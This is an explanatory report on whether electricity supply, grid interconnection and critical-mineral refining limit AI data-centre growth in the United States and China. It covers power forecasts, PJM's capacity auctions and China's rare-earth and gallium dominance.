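# Electricity, grids and critical minerals as limits on AI computing in the United States and China

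## What an AI data centre needs, from power lines to rare earths

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train artificial intelligence models and then run them for users. The computers' processing capacity, called compute, comes mostly from accelerators, which are chips designed for AI calculations. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Huawei's Ascend series. The leading accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips placed beside them, to get data fast enough. A site also needs a great deal of electricity in one place at all hours. The makers of its chips and electrical equipment depend on metals that come mostly from Chinese refineries. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether electricity or metals will slow the spread of AI, and in which country.

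The disagreement exists because AI machines draw so much power in so little space. A server rack is a cabinet a little over two metres tall, and in an ordinary data centre it draws about 10 kilowatts (kW). Nvidia's AI rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kW, as much as 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. About 6,000 of these racks, with their cooling, draw a gigawatt (GW), or a million kilowatts. That is as much as around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) put AI's worldwide draw in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand.

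### From the power plant to the rack

Electricity leaves a power plant at around 20 kilovolts (kV), according to TANC's *Understanding Transmission*, a guide from a Californian transmission agency. Transformers then raise the voltage to 230, 500 or even 765 kV for transmission, leaving the power almost the same. Because power equals voltage times current, a higher voltage means a lower current. The power a wire loses as heat grows with the square of the current, so going from 20 to 500 kV divides the current by 25 and the loss in a given wire by 625.

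The transmission line ends at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage again, switches can cut off a faulty line, and regulators and capacitors help keep the voltage steady. Power then enters the local wires of the distribution system at 4,160 to 34,500 volts, according to *How Transmission Works*, a fact sheet from PJM, the company that runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest.

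Large AI data centres connect directly to the high-voltage transmission network rather than to local power lines. Such a connection is economical only for customers that use large amounts of energy, according to CPUC, California's utility regulator. Big cloud companies' data centres can draw 100 megawatts (MW) or more, and at that size they need their own substations and transmission-level connections, according to IEEE's *Data Center Power*. Their developers therefore have to wait for things that small customers don't, such as room on a transmission line and very large transformers. Interconnection is the study, approval and construction required before a power plant or large consumer may use the grid. A developer who cannot wait may instead build generators at the data centre, which is called on-site or "behind-the-meter" power.

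On site, more transformers step the voltage down and feed automatic transfer switches, which connect the data centre to either the utility's supply or its backup generators. Generators take time to start, so an uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries, provides power in the meantime. The backup generators typically burn diesel. Plans for one data centre in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 of them. Distribution units in each rack then divide the power among the servers. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, according to the training site MEP Academy. Fans can cool an ordinary rack, but an AI rack needs liquid running through metal plates on the chips, and chillers or cooling towers outside to get rid of the heat.

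The equipment around the GPUs also uses a lot of power. Epoch AI estimated that, at full load, a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, all the computing equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole facility draws 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. Together, these ratios mean the facility draws about 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, so only about 410 MW of every gigawatt entering the site reaches them. They are based mainly on specifications for one generation of Nvidia hardware, and Epoch AI's database of sites uses about 1.3 for the last ratio. Two "gigawatt" announcements may therefore describe quite different amounts of compute if one company counted the whole site and the other only the computing equipment.

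The grid stores very little electricity, so grid operators have to adjust power plants' output to match demand at every moment, according to *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. AI makes this harder because its demand can change so quickly. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2026 that the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, which is one reason data centre operators are installing batteries. Sudden drops in demand can also disturb the grid. The *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes an event in the eastern grid in which data centres and similar users switched to their backup supply. About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, and frequency and voltage jumped.

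### Power, energy and the capacity that counts

Power is a rate, and energy is that rate multiplied by time. EIA's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* gives the example of a generator that runs at 1 MW for an hour and produces 1 megawatt-hour. At half output, it would produce half as much. A data centre that drew 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), roughly as much as Seattle, which uses about 9 TWh a year. People who write about climate or fuel tend to count in TWh, but the relevant figure for whether a grid can take on another data centre is gigawatts at the busiest hour.

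At the end of 2025 the United States had about 1,281 GW of generating capacity by EIA's count, which mostly uses summer ratings instead of nameplate capacity, the most a plant can produce under ideal conditions. It generated 4,429 TWh over the year, an average of 506 GW, or 39% of the maximum. Most of the other 61% isn't spare, because solar panels produce nothing at night, some plants are down for repair, and others run only for a few hours on the hottest days.

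Planners care about firm capacity, the power that a plant or a system can be counted on to supply when demand is highest. North American grids added 30.5 GW of solar nameplate capacity in the year before summer 2026, which NERC counted as 16.4 GW at peak demand. Across the continent, NERC credits solar with 60% of nameplate capacity at the peak hour and wind with 20%. The solar figure overstates how well panels can supply a data centre, because the summer peak usually falls in daylight and the servers run all night. NERC uses lower figures for risky hours after the peak.

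The reserve margin compares firm capacity with expected peak demand:

reserve margin = (firm capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

For summer 2026, PJM expected 187,427 MW of firm capacity and a peak demand of 148,509 MW, after subtracting the demand that customers have agreed to cut when asked. The difference is 38,918 MW, a margin of 26.2%. PJM's target is 18.6%, to allow for heat waves and breakdowns. About 9.5 GW of new round-the-clock demand would bring the margin down to the target if nobody built another plant.

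A region can have a comfortable margin and still be unable to supply a particular site, because the margin counts power plants across the region but not the wires between them and the customer. The main Texas grid entered the same summer with a margin of 67.9%, far above its target of 13.75%. NERC still warned that in the far west of the state, where both demand and generation have grown quickly, transmission lines could reach capacity on a still evening and force operators to cut off customers.

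### From ore to finished part

Rare earths are seventeen metallic elements: scandium, yttrium and the fifteen lanthanides. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* (2026) divides them into light ones, such as neodymium and praseodymium, and heavy ones, such as dysprosium and terbium. Manufacturers use them in products such as magnets, lasers, polishing compounds and ceramic capacitors. Rock with enough of them to mine is scarce, although the elements themselves are not rare in the Earth's crust. Even a high-grade deposit usually contains less than 10% by weight.

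The IEA lists the stages that turn rare earth ore into a magnet. A mine digs up the ore, and a mill crushes it and concentrates the useful minerals. A chemical plant then separates the concentrate into oxides, one for each element. The IEA calls this separation the technical core of the process. The lanthanides have similar electron structures and atomic sizes, so they react in nearly the same way, and the plant has to repeat almost the same chemical step many times to separate them. Any thorium or uranium in the ore must also be removed and disposed of. Another plant reduces the oxide to metal, to 99.9% purity for some uses. An alloy maker combines the metal with other elements, such as neodymium with iron and boron, and a magnet maker turns the alloy powder into a finished part.

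"Critical minerals" is a legal term that covers much more than rare earths. Under the US Energy Act of 2020, as summarised in the US Geological Survey's *What is a critical mineral?*, a critical mineral is essential to the country's economy or security, has a supply chain that is vulnerable to disruption, and serves an essential function in some product. The Survey's 2025 list contains 60 minerals, 16 of which are rare earths. The others include copper, aluminium and silicon, as well as gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors and optics. News reports often mistakenly call gallium and germanium rare earths. The distinction matters because a government can restrict one group without restricting the other, and a new rare earth mine does not increase the supply of gallium.

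For most of these materials, owning the ore matters less than owning the plant that refines it. The United States is the world's second-largest miner of rare earths, but in 2025 it still depended on imports for 67% of its consumption of most of them. It bought from China, Malaysia, Estonia and Japan, of which the Congressional Research Service names only China as a leading miner. China does about 60% of the world's rare earth mining and about 90% of the separation.

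Gallium is the extreme case, since its supply depends on refineries for other metals rather than on gallium mines. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, and refiners recover most of the world's gallium while processing bauxite, as USGS's *Gallium* (2025) sets out. A country with plenty of bauxite gets no gallium unless its refineries install the equipment to recover it. The world produced only about 760 tonnes of the basic, low-purity metal in 2024. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2026), and China now accounts for 99% of the world total.

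Ore still sets some limits. A separation plant can recover only the elements in its feedstock, and a refinery without its own mine has to buy concentrate. But planned investment outside the dominant supplier favours mining over processing. IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* projects that by 2035 the planned rare earth refineries there could handle only around two-thirds of expected mine output, and that planned magnet production would amount to about one-third.

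### Which shortage sets the pace

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the pace, so that more of any other input would not speed things up. Suppose a company has a building with power for 1,000 AI racks of 100 kW each, which with the overheads above takes about 160 MW, and its supplier has delivered 600. Chips are the binding constraint. Another 50 MW would change nothing, while another 100 racks would raise the site's compute by a sixth. Now suppose that all 1,000 racks have arrived and the utility can deliver only 96 MW. That runs 600 of them. Power binds, and the other 400 racks stay in the warehouse however many more the supplier ships. In both cases

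working racks = the smaller of (racks delivered) and (megawatts available ÷ 0.16)

When one shortage is relieved, another becomes the constraint. Newer accelerators can ease a power shortage without any new supply, because they do more calculations per watt. Spending more can also help, up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware for a gigawatt of servers costs about $30 billion, so a company will pay well over the usual price for electricity rather than leave that equipment idle. Ostrovsky concludes from this that American developers will probably find the power they need. The IEA is less sure that paying more gets power sooner, since gas turbines, the usual choice for on-site power, are in short supply.

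American companies have the best accelerators but have trouble getting enough power to run them. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) found that planned generation and transmission lag behind what new data centres and other large users need. Chips are also scarce in the United States, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last through at least the end of 2027. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and has some to spare, but it lacks advanced accelerators. It also has the refineries for rare earths, and in 2025 it announced export controls that require a government licence to export seven of these elements. The controls give China leverage only if the United States cannot avoid the loss of supply in time.

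Claims about these limits are best judged by taking the questions in order. The first is how much power AI computing will need, and by what year. The second is how much firm capacity the grid can deliver to actual sites by then, and how much developers can add themselves. Any shortfall between the two is the power shortage, and it limits computing only if chips, money and the consent of local communities are not scarcer still. For China, the question is how much compute its spare electricity can yield with the chips it can get. For minerals, the first questions are which material is involved, at which stage China controls it and which part it goes into. The next are how the export rules are worded, which stocks and substitutes would soften a cutoff, and how long refineries elsewhere would need to take over. The question of how a delay affects AI deployment or national advantage comes last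 because the answer depends on the other constraints. For example, a site loses no compute from a substation that arrives six months late if its chips are eight months late.

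## Estimating how much power AI computing will need

Forecasters estimate AI's power demand in two ways. A bottom-up estimate multiplies the number of chips by the power each one draws, then adds the power used by the equipment around them. A top-down estimate projects demand for a whole country or a utility's territory from past growth, investment and customers' requests to connect. Bottom-up estimates are better for the present and the next two years or so, because chip makers report their sales and customers order ahead. Top-down estimates extend further into the future, but they often include projects that nobody has begun to build. Many published forecasts combine the two methods.

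### From chips to gigawatts

The bottom-up calculation is a multiplication:

site power = number of accelerators × rated power of each × overhead

Rated power is what a chip draws at full load. Epoch AI multiplies it by 2.5 to include servers, networking and cooling, which is roughly the 2.44 worked out in the previous section. One million accelerators rated at 1.2 kW each would therefore draw 1.2 GW by themselves and 3 GW in total. Over a year, they would use 26.3 TWh at full load, or about 21 TWh at an average load of 80%.

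Both the overhead and the load are uncertain. For big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies by about 1.2 instead of 1.4 to account for cooling and power losses, which lowers the estimate for the million chips to 2.5 GW.

The 80% load is more doubtful. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that servers training AI models run at 80% of their computing capability on average. For inference (running a finished model for users), they assume 20% by 2030, because operators have to install enough servers for the busiest hour and many sit idle the rest of the time. These assumptions come from industry experts, and there are few measurements to confirm them.

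An idle AI server still draws about 20% of its rated power. If a busy server draws all of its rated power, an inference server that is busy 20% of the time averages (0.2 × 100%) + (0.8 × 20%) = 36%. A million chips used only for inference would then consume about 9.5 TWh a year, less than half the figure above. Their site would still need the 3 GW supply for the hours when all of them are busy.

Epoch AI applied the same multiplication to the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sold from 2022 to 2025, and got about 30 GW of AI capacity worldwide at the end of 2025. It had to extrapolate some of the last quarter's sales, and it left out smaller chip makers. The estimate is the power data centres would need if every chip sold were installed and running at full load. Business Today (2026) gave the unrounded figure of 29.6 GW, 11.8 GW of it for the chips themselves, but wrongly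 described it as power that data centres "were using". Drawing 30 GW all year, AI would use 263 TWh, more than half of what the IEA estimates all the world's data centres used in 2025. AI's actual consumption was lower, since much of the capacity was added during the year and chips rarely all run at full load.

In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record power capacity of computing equipment at a single site, excluding cooling, had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026, and by November Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had reached about 1,037 MW. The trend is based on six records, and the 90% confidence interval for the doubling time is 8 to 13 months. The record sites that companies plan for 2028 have only about half the power expected from the trend. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown because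 the dates and sizes are uncertain. Even if growth in the largest site slows, growth in total power demand might not, since companies can build more sites instead of bigger ones.

### Forecasts for the world and the United States

The IEA expects consumption by all data centres to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Their average power demand would rise from 55 GW to 108 GW. The IEA expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple over the same period, growing by about 25% a year. It grew by 50% in 2025, but the IEA thinks shortages of chips and electrical equipment make faster growth unlikely in the next few years. The 2025 figure for all data centres is also uncertain. The research firm Gartner forecast 565 TWh for 2026, a rise of 26%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). That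 implies about 448 TWh in 2025, well below the IEA's figure.

Smith and colleagues calculated the electricity use of US data centres by multiplying the number of installed servers by their average power, then adding storage, networking and cooling. They estimate that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, and project 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh, or 11.8%, in 2030. When they changed the inputs one at a time, the 2030 figure fell to 578 TWh with 15% fewer accelerators and to 590 TWh with accelerators that last four years instead of five. It rose to 782 TWh, the largest change from any input they varied, when they assumed that inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle. With all the uncertainties combined, the range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh.

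Two assumptions push the estimate up. The first is that all of the world's custom AI accelerators, such as Google's, are in the United States, though some are abroad. The second is that grid power is unlimited, so the result is closer to how much power the industry wants than to how much it will get.

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, relies more on the list of planned projects. Its 2026 forecast puts US data centres at 194 GW in 2035, nearly half for AI. Tom's Hardware reported that the firm's forecast for 2035 had been 106 GW seven months earlier and roughly 78 GW in April 2025. The latest increase came mostly from new proposals rather than construction. BloombergNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that data centres with over 23 GW of computing capacity were under construction worldwide.

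### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) stated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Anthropic buys a great deal of compute and was arguing for faster permits, so it had an interest in a high estimate. One of its two methods combined outside forecasts, including a RAND projection of 117 GW for AI worldwide in 2028, with the US share of global data centre power use, which is almost half. The other started from a single training run, which Anthropic expected to need a 5 GW data centre in 2028. Training at a handful of competing companies would therefore need 20–25 GW, and inference would need about as much again or more.

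The United States could still reach 50 GW by the end of 2028. BloombergNEF expects the country to have 64% of the world's AI chips, measured by power, in 2033. If its share was the same at the end of 2025, it had about 19 GW of Epoch AI's worldwide 30 GW and would need to add about 10 GW a year to reach 50 GW. No more than 7.1 GW of data centre capacity of any kind has ever joined the US grid in one year, so developers would have to beat that record three years in a row or build a lot of on-site power.

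Anthropic's forecast for individual sites looks about right for 2027 but too high for 2028. It expected to use a 2 GW data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns, should have 1,531 MW of computing equipment by February 2027, according to Epoch AI, or about 2.1 GW with cooling. The largest site due by mid-2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW, or roughly 3 GW with cooling. A 5 GW training run that year would therefore have to be spread across several sites.

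### Why the forecasts differ

Much of the disagreement between the estimates disappears when they are in the same units. The last column below assumes that capacity runs at full power all year, so it gives an upper limit wherever the published figure is in gigawatts.

| Source and year | What it covers | Published figure | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | World, AI only | 30 GW at full load | At most 263 TWh a year |
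| IEA, 2025 | World, all data centres | 485 TWh | 55 GW on average |
| IEA, 2030 | World, all data centres | 950 TWh | 108 GW on average |
| Anthropic, 2028 | US, AI only | 50 GW of capacity | At most 438 TWh a year |
| Smith and colleagues, 2030 | US, all data centres | 649 TWh | 74 GW on average |
| BloombergNEF, in Tom's Hardware, 2035 | US, all data centres | 194 GW | At most 1,700 TWh a year |

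The 1,700 TWh in the last row would be about 40% of the electricity the United States used in 2025, but BloombergNEF expects data centres to use only about 20% of US electricity in 2035. Unless total US consumption doubles, the 194 GW must be capacity or peak demand, and average use would be well below it.

A third quantity, the size of the grid connection, is larger still. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of the connection capacity they have requested, because they keep spare equipment and need room for maintenance. On that basis, an average demand of 74 GW in 2030 corresponds to 148 GW of connections. The IEA adds that a new data centre often asks for a bigger connection than it needs at first and fills up with servers gradually. Adding up connection requests can therefore give a total that is twice the average demand.

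Requests for power also include projects that will never be built. A developer comparing sites in three states can ask a utility in each for power, and all three may add the same data centre to their forecasts. Other developers request a grid connection before they have customers or financing. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that developers will build half of the proposed data centres over 100 MW, and that half of those built, or a quarter of those proposed, will reach their planned power. This is an industry research group's judgement, not a measured completion rate, but it suggests that proposals are weak evidence of future power demand.

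Estimates of current AI capacity differ too. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, published *Scaling Intelligence* in August 2025 with forecasts by Epoch AI. The paper put US AI capacity at 5 GW and projected over 50 GW by 2030. Only a few months later, Epoch AI estimated worldwide capacity at 30 GW. Growth can't explain a gap that large, so most of it must come from differences in how capacity was counted. A projection that starts from the 5 GW therefore can't be compared directly with a forecast based on the 30 GW.

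### Efficiency against heavier use

The energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen by at least 90% a year, according to the IEA. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A billion such messages a day would need 25 MW on average.

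AI agents, which carry out jobs with many steps, use far more electricity. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* (2026) explains that an agent splits a job into many calls to a model, looks things up and checks its results. This also adds work for the ordinary servers around the GPUs. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites IEA estimates of about 1.1 watt-hours of GPU electricity for a standard agent request and about 50 for one with reasoning, where the model works through a problem at length. A billion agent requests with reasoning a day would need about 2.1 GW for the GPUs alone. Forecasters therefore have to guess what people will use AI for, as well as how many will use it.

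The energy needed for a given task falls faster than hardware efficiency improves, because better software also reduces it. AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record sites fit this rate. Their computing capacity doubles every seven months, as Epoch AI found, while their power doubles every ten. Compute therefore multiplies by about 3.3 a year and power by 2.3, so each watt provides about 43% more compute every year. Companies have used the gain to build bigger systems, and their power use has still risen.

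The power needed for training can be estimated the same way. The compute used to train the largest models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to EPRI. EPRI assumes that each year to 2030, hardware will become 33–52% more efficient and training runs will get 10–20% longer, which spreads the energy over more time. If compute keeps growing at its past rate, the power needed for one run will grow between 2.3-fold (4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20)) and 2.9-fold (4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10)) a year. Efficiency could still reduce demand if larger models stopped being worth their cost. EPRI named this as a key uncertainty but found little sign of it in 2025.

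### The overbuilding objection

The energy analyst Amory Lovins thinks utilities risk wasting hundreds of billions of dollars on power for data centres that may never open. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) cites a 1999 forecast by the US coal industry that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Investors built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed, and data centres' share was only 4.4% in 2023. Lovins saw the same pattern in the AI boom. Forecasts had soared, but US grid electricity use fell in 2023 and rose only 2% in 2024, when data centres' share rose to 4.5%. A power plant takes decades to pay off, so if the data centre it was meant for fails, other customers may have to pay for the plant.

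Some more recent forecasts have also been far too high, and others have been too low. Brookings cited an estimate that data centres worldwide could use nearly 1,050 TWh by 2026, about twice Gartner's forecast for that year. A 2023 forecast cited by Anthropic projected that AI would need 14–19 GW worldwide in 2028, but Epoch AI counted about 30 GW in 2025. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence*, which drew on expert assessments from 2023, projected that data centres would use between 4.6% and 9.1% of US electricity in 2030. BloombergNEF already puts the share at 5.9%.

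US electricity consumption has risen since Lovins wrote. It reached a record 4,195 TWh in 2025, and in June the EIA forecast 4,271 TWh for 2026, according to *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site TechNews. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports that by October the EIA expected growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. Commercial customers, which include data centres, used 2.9% more electricity in 2025, while industry used only 0.7% more. The EIA expects commercial use to grow another 3.7% in 2026. National demand had grown by less than 1% a year on average in the two decades before the AI boom, so the increase is now visible in national statistics, though 2% a year is still modest.

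Growth so far is also roughly in line with the Berkeley Lab projection. If data centre consumption rose at a constant percentage rate from 192 TWh in 2024 to 464 TWh in 2028, it would pass about 240 TWh in 2025. BloombergNEF's 5.9% share, applied to total US consumption that year, gives 248 TWh. The annual increases would then have to become much larger. On the same path, data centres would add about 60 TWh in 2026, two-thirds of the increase the EIA expects for the whole country. Between 2028 and 2030 they would have to add over 90 TWh a year, as much as the EIA's expected national increase for 2026.

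Lovins has a stronger case worldwide, where he expected data centres to account for 5–10% of the growth in electricity use up to 2030. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their consumption rose by 17% in 2025, or about 70 TWh, while total electricity demand rose by 3%. Data centres therefore accounted for about 8% of that year's growth.

The objection is stronger for forecasts that look further ahead. Customers order accelerators between six months and two years ahead, and Smith and colleagues warn that shipment forecasts are especially uncertain beyond that. Orders therefore support a projection for 2028 much better than one for 2030. BloombergNEF's figure for 2035 is based almost entirely on proposals, and BloombergNEF raised it by 83% in seven months.

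## Judging how much power the US grid can deliver, and when

Whether the United States can power the data centres in these forecasts depends on generation, power lines and permission to connect. A region may have too few power plants to meet its own demand at the busiest hour. Another may have enough plants but too few lines to carry their output to a particular site. Where plants and lines could serve a site, its developer may still be waiting for the studies and agreements needed to connect. Each shortage needs a different remedy. A new plant in Ohio doesn't help a site in Virginia if the lines between them are full, and building more plants or lines doesn't help a developer who is still waiting for a connection study.

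A shortage of generation shows up in reserve margins and in capacity auctions, where a grid operator buys firm capacity in advance. A shortage of transmission lines shows up in higher costs, because when the lines from a cheap plant are full, the operator has to run a more expensive plant closer to customers. A magazine article, Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), puts the cost of this congestion and similar inefficiencies at $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before. Slow approval shows up as long queues. Plants and lines can fall short together, as NERC's latest long-term assessment found. One shortage can also worsen another, since a developer often can't connect until the utility has built a line.

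### How interconnection works

A developer that wants to connect a power plant sends a request to the grid operator and joins a queue. Engineers then carry out a system impact study, in which they add the plant to a computer model of the grid at peak demand, look for lines and transformers that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading them. If the developer accepts that cost, the operator works out how to connect the plant physically and quotes a price for that too. The developer can still withdraw at this point. If it goes ahead, it signs an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts building the upgrades.

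The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34.2 months, which leaves about 21 months for construction. This split is rough because the two medians cover different groups of projects, but it suggests that studies and negotiation take longer than building.

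Developers have withdrawn 72% of the grid connection requests submitted since 2000. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at the system impact study, when developers learn what the upgrades will cost. Some developers, like those of data centres, had applied before they had customers, or in several places for the same project.

Each withdrawal can invalidate the studies of projects further back in the queue. Suppose plant A needs a $60 million transformer, and the operator adds the transformer to its grid model before studying plant B. B's study shows no overload, so B expects to pay almost nothing. If A then withdraws, nobody is paying for the transformer, so the operator has to study B again and B may owe the $60 million. If B also withdraws, the same thing can happen to plant C. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million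 to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Because costs are hard to predict, developers submit more speculative requests, which lengthens the queue.

Every US grid has more generating capacity waiting to connect than its peak demand, but this is weak evidence of future supply. Developers have withdrawn 72% of their requests to connect. If they withdraw the same share of capacity, 100 GW in a queue will become 28 GW of plants, and even less firm capacity if many of those plants are solar or wind farms.

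### How a data centre gets connected

The engineering is similar for a large consumer, except that the study checks whether the grid can deliver power to the site rather than take power from it. The developer usually applies to the local utility, which studies the request, quotes a price for the lines and substations, and builds them after signing a contract. PJM has no queue for data centres (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). Utilities tell PJM how much new demand they expect from large consumers, and PJM adds it to its forecast.

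A utility can therefore agree to connect a data centre even if nobody has agreed to build a power plant for it. Under PJM's standard service, a large data centre would probably have to wait for all the network upgrades needed to supply it reliably, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. A shortage of wires thus delays the data centre itself, while a shortage of generation may not, though it raises prices and the risk of blackouts for everyone in the region.

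PJM's independent market monitor wanted to change this by making large consumers wait in a queue to connect until both the generation and the transmission to serve them were in place. The monitor filed a complaint with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets and interstate transmission. FERC denied it, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*.

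Texas has the larger volume of connection requests relative to its size. ERCOT, which supplies about 90% of the state's electricity, had 143.5 GW of data centres seeking to connect in October 2025, according to Works in Progress, while its record demand from all customers is 85.9 GW. Uptime Institute's rule of thumb, that a quarter of large proposed data centres will reach their planned power, would cut the requests to about 36 GW, which is still 42% of the record. ERCOT entered summer 2026 with a reserve margin of 67.9%, but it forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028. The reliability of that forecast depends mostly on how many of the proposed data centres are built.

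PJM told FERC that data centre demand in its region could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). For the near-term years of its next forecast, due in January 2027, PJM wants utilities to show firm commitments such as a service or construction contract. Utilities also have to ask customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere.

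### What PJM's capacity auction shows

Power plant owners in PJM earn money by selling energy and by promising to have their plants available. The price of that promise is set in a capacity auction, normally held more than three years before the capacity is needed. PJM forecasts peak demand and works out how much firm capacity would limit shortages to one day in ten years. Plant owners offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day, and customers can offer to cut their demand instead. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and buys more when capacity is cheap. All accepted sellers within an area get the same price. Owners can infer from a low price that the region has plenty of capacity and that an old plant may not be worth keeping. A high price should encourage investors to build.

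The amount PJM needs is

requirement = forecast peak × (1 + target margin) × firm share of maximum output

PJM's latest capacity auction, in July 2026, covered the year starting in June 2028. The forecast peak was 165,954 MW, according to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). PJM set a target margin of 20% above that peak and counted about 78% of its resources' maximum output as firm, so it needed 156,013 MW of firm capacity. It bought 138,318 MW in the auction, and utilities that arrange their own capacity supplied another 10,864 MW, which left PJM 6,831 MW short. The price reached the cap of $325 per megawatt-day.

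The table uses figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Year starting in June | Price per MW-day | Target reserve margin | Margin obtained | Capacity bought × price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% | $16.4 billion |
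| 2028 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% | $16.4 billion |

The 14.7% is well below the 26.2% that NERC's figures give for summer 2026, mostly because demand is higher. A margin of 14.7% over the forecast peak implies about 190 GW of supply, close to NERC's 187 GW, but demand rises from 148.5 GW to 166 GW. Perhaps 7 or 8 GW of that increase comes from a difference in accounting, because NERC subtracts the demand that customers have agreed to cut, while PJM counts it as supply.

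PJM (2026) expects to run with slimmer reserves and more risk, though missing the requirement doesn't make blackouts certain. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator looked further ahead. In its worst case, some customers would lose power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times PJM's standard (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*).

### Why high prices have brought so few plants

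The price for 2028 was eleven times the price for 2024, yet the July auction attracted only 525 MW of new generation and upgrades to existing plants. The firm capacity on offer rose by 3,447 MW, but mostly because PJM gave existing plants more credit, some switched from coal to gas, and others returned to the auction after skipping the last one.

The price cap may be part of the explanation. PJM and FERC set it with the region's governors to protect customers and investors from sudden price changes. PJM acknowledges that a cap can reduce investment. But when it simulated the July auction without one, it got only 77 MW more, while the price rose to $554.72 across most of the region and the total bill rose by $13.3 billion. Nearly every available plant was already in the auction. The simulation used the offers sellers had made under the cap, so it can't show whether years of higher prices would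 have led companies to build more plants.

An investor who saw the July auction price and then applied to connect a plant would have been too late. PJM held the auction 23 months before the delivery year, but the median plant that signed an interconnection agreement in 2023 had waited 34 months for the agreement alone. These delays had already made capacity scarcer. According to Works in Progress, PJM's $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more had been connected.

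High prices do little to discourage data centres either. Each gigawatt added to the peak raises the capacity requirement by about 940 MW, which costs $112 million a year at the capped price. Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware in a gigawatt of servers costs $30 billion, so the annual capacity charge is about 0.4% of that. Households and factories that use no AI also pay the higher price for their capacity.

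### How much of the shortfall is a forecast

PJM's shortage for 2028 is the gap between the capacity actually offered and a forecast of peak demand. By the formula above, lowering that forecast by 7.3 GW, or about 4%, would have eliminated the shortage. Much of the disputed demand comes from data centres that don't exist yet.

PJM planned a special "backstop" purchase of about 6,800 MW to fill the gap. In November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their demand forecasts for large customers (Howland 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If that estimate holds, the lower forecasts will have removed over 90% of the shortage within four months, without any new plants. PJM will recalculate the amount before buying anything.

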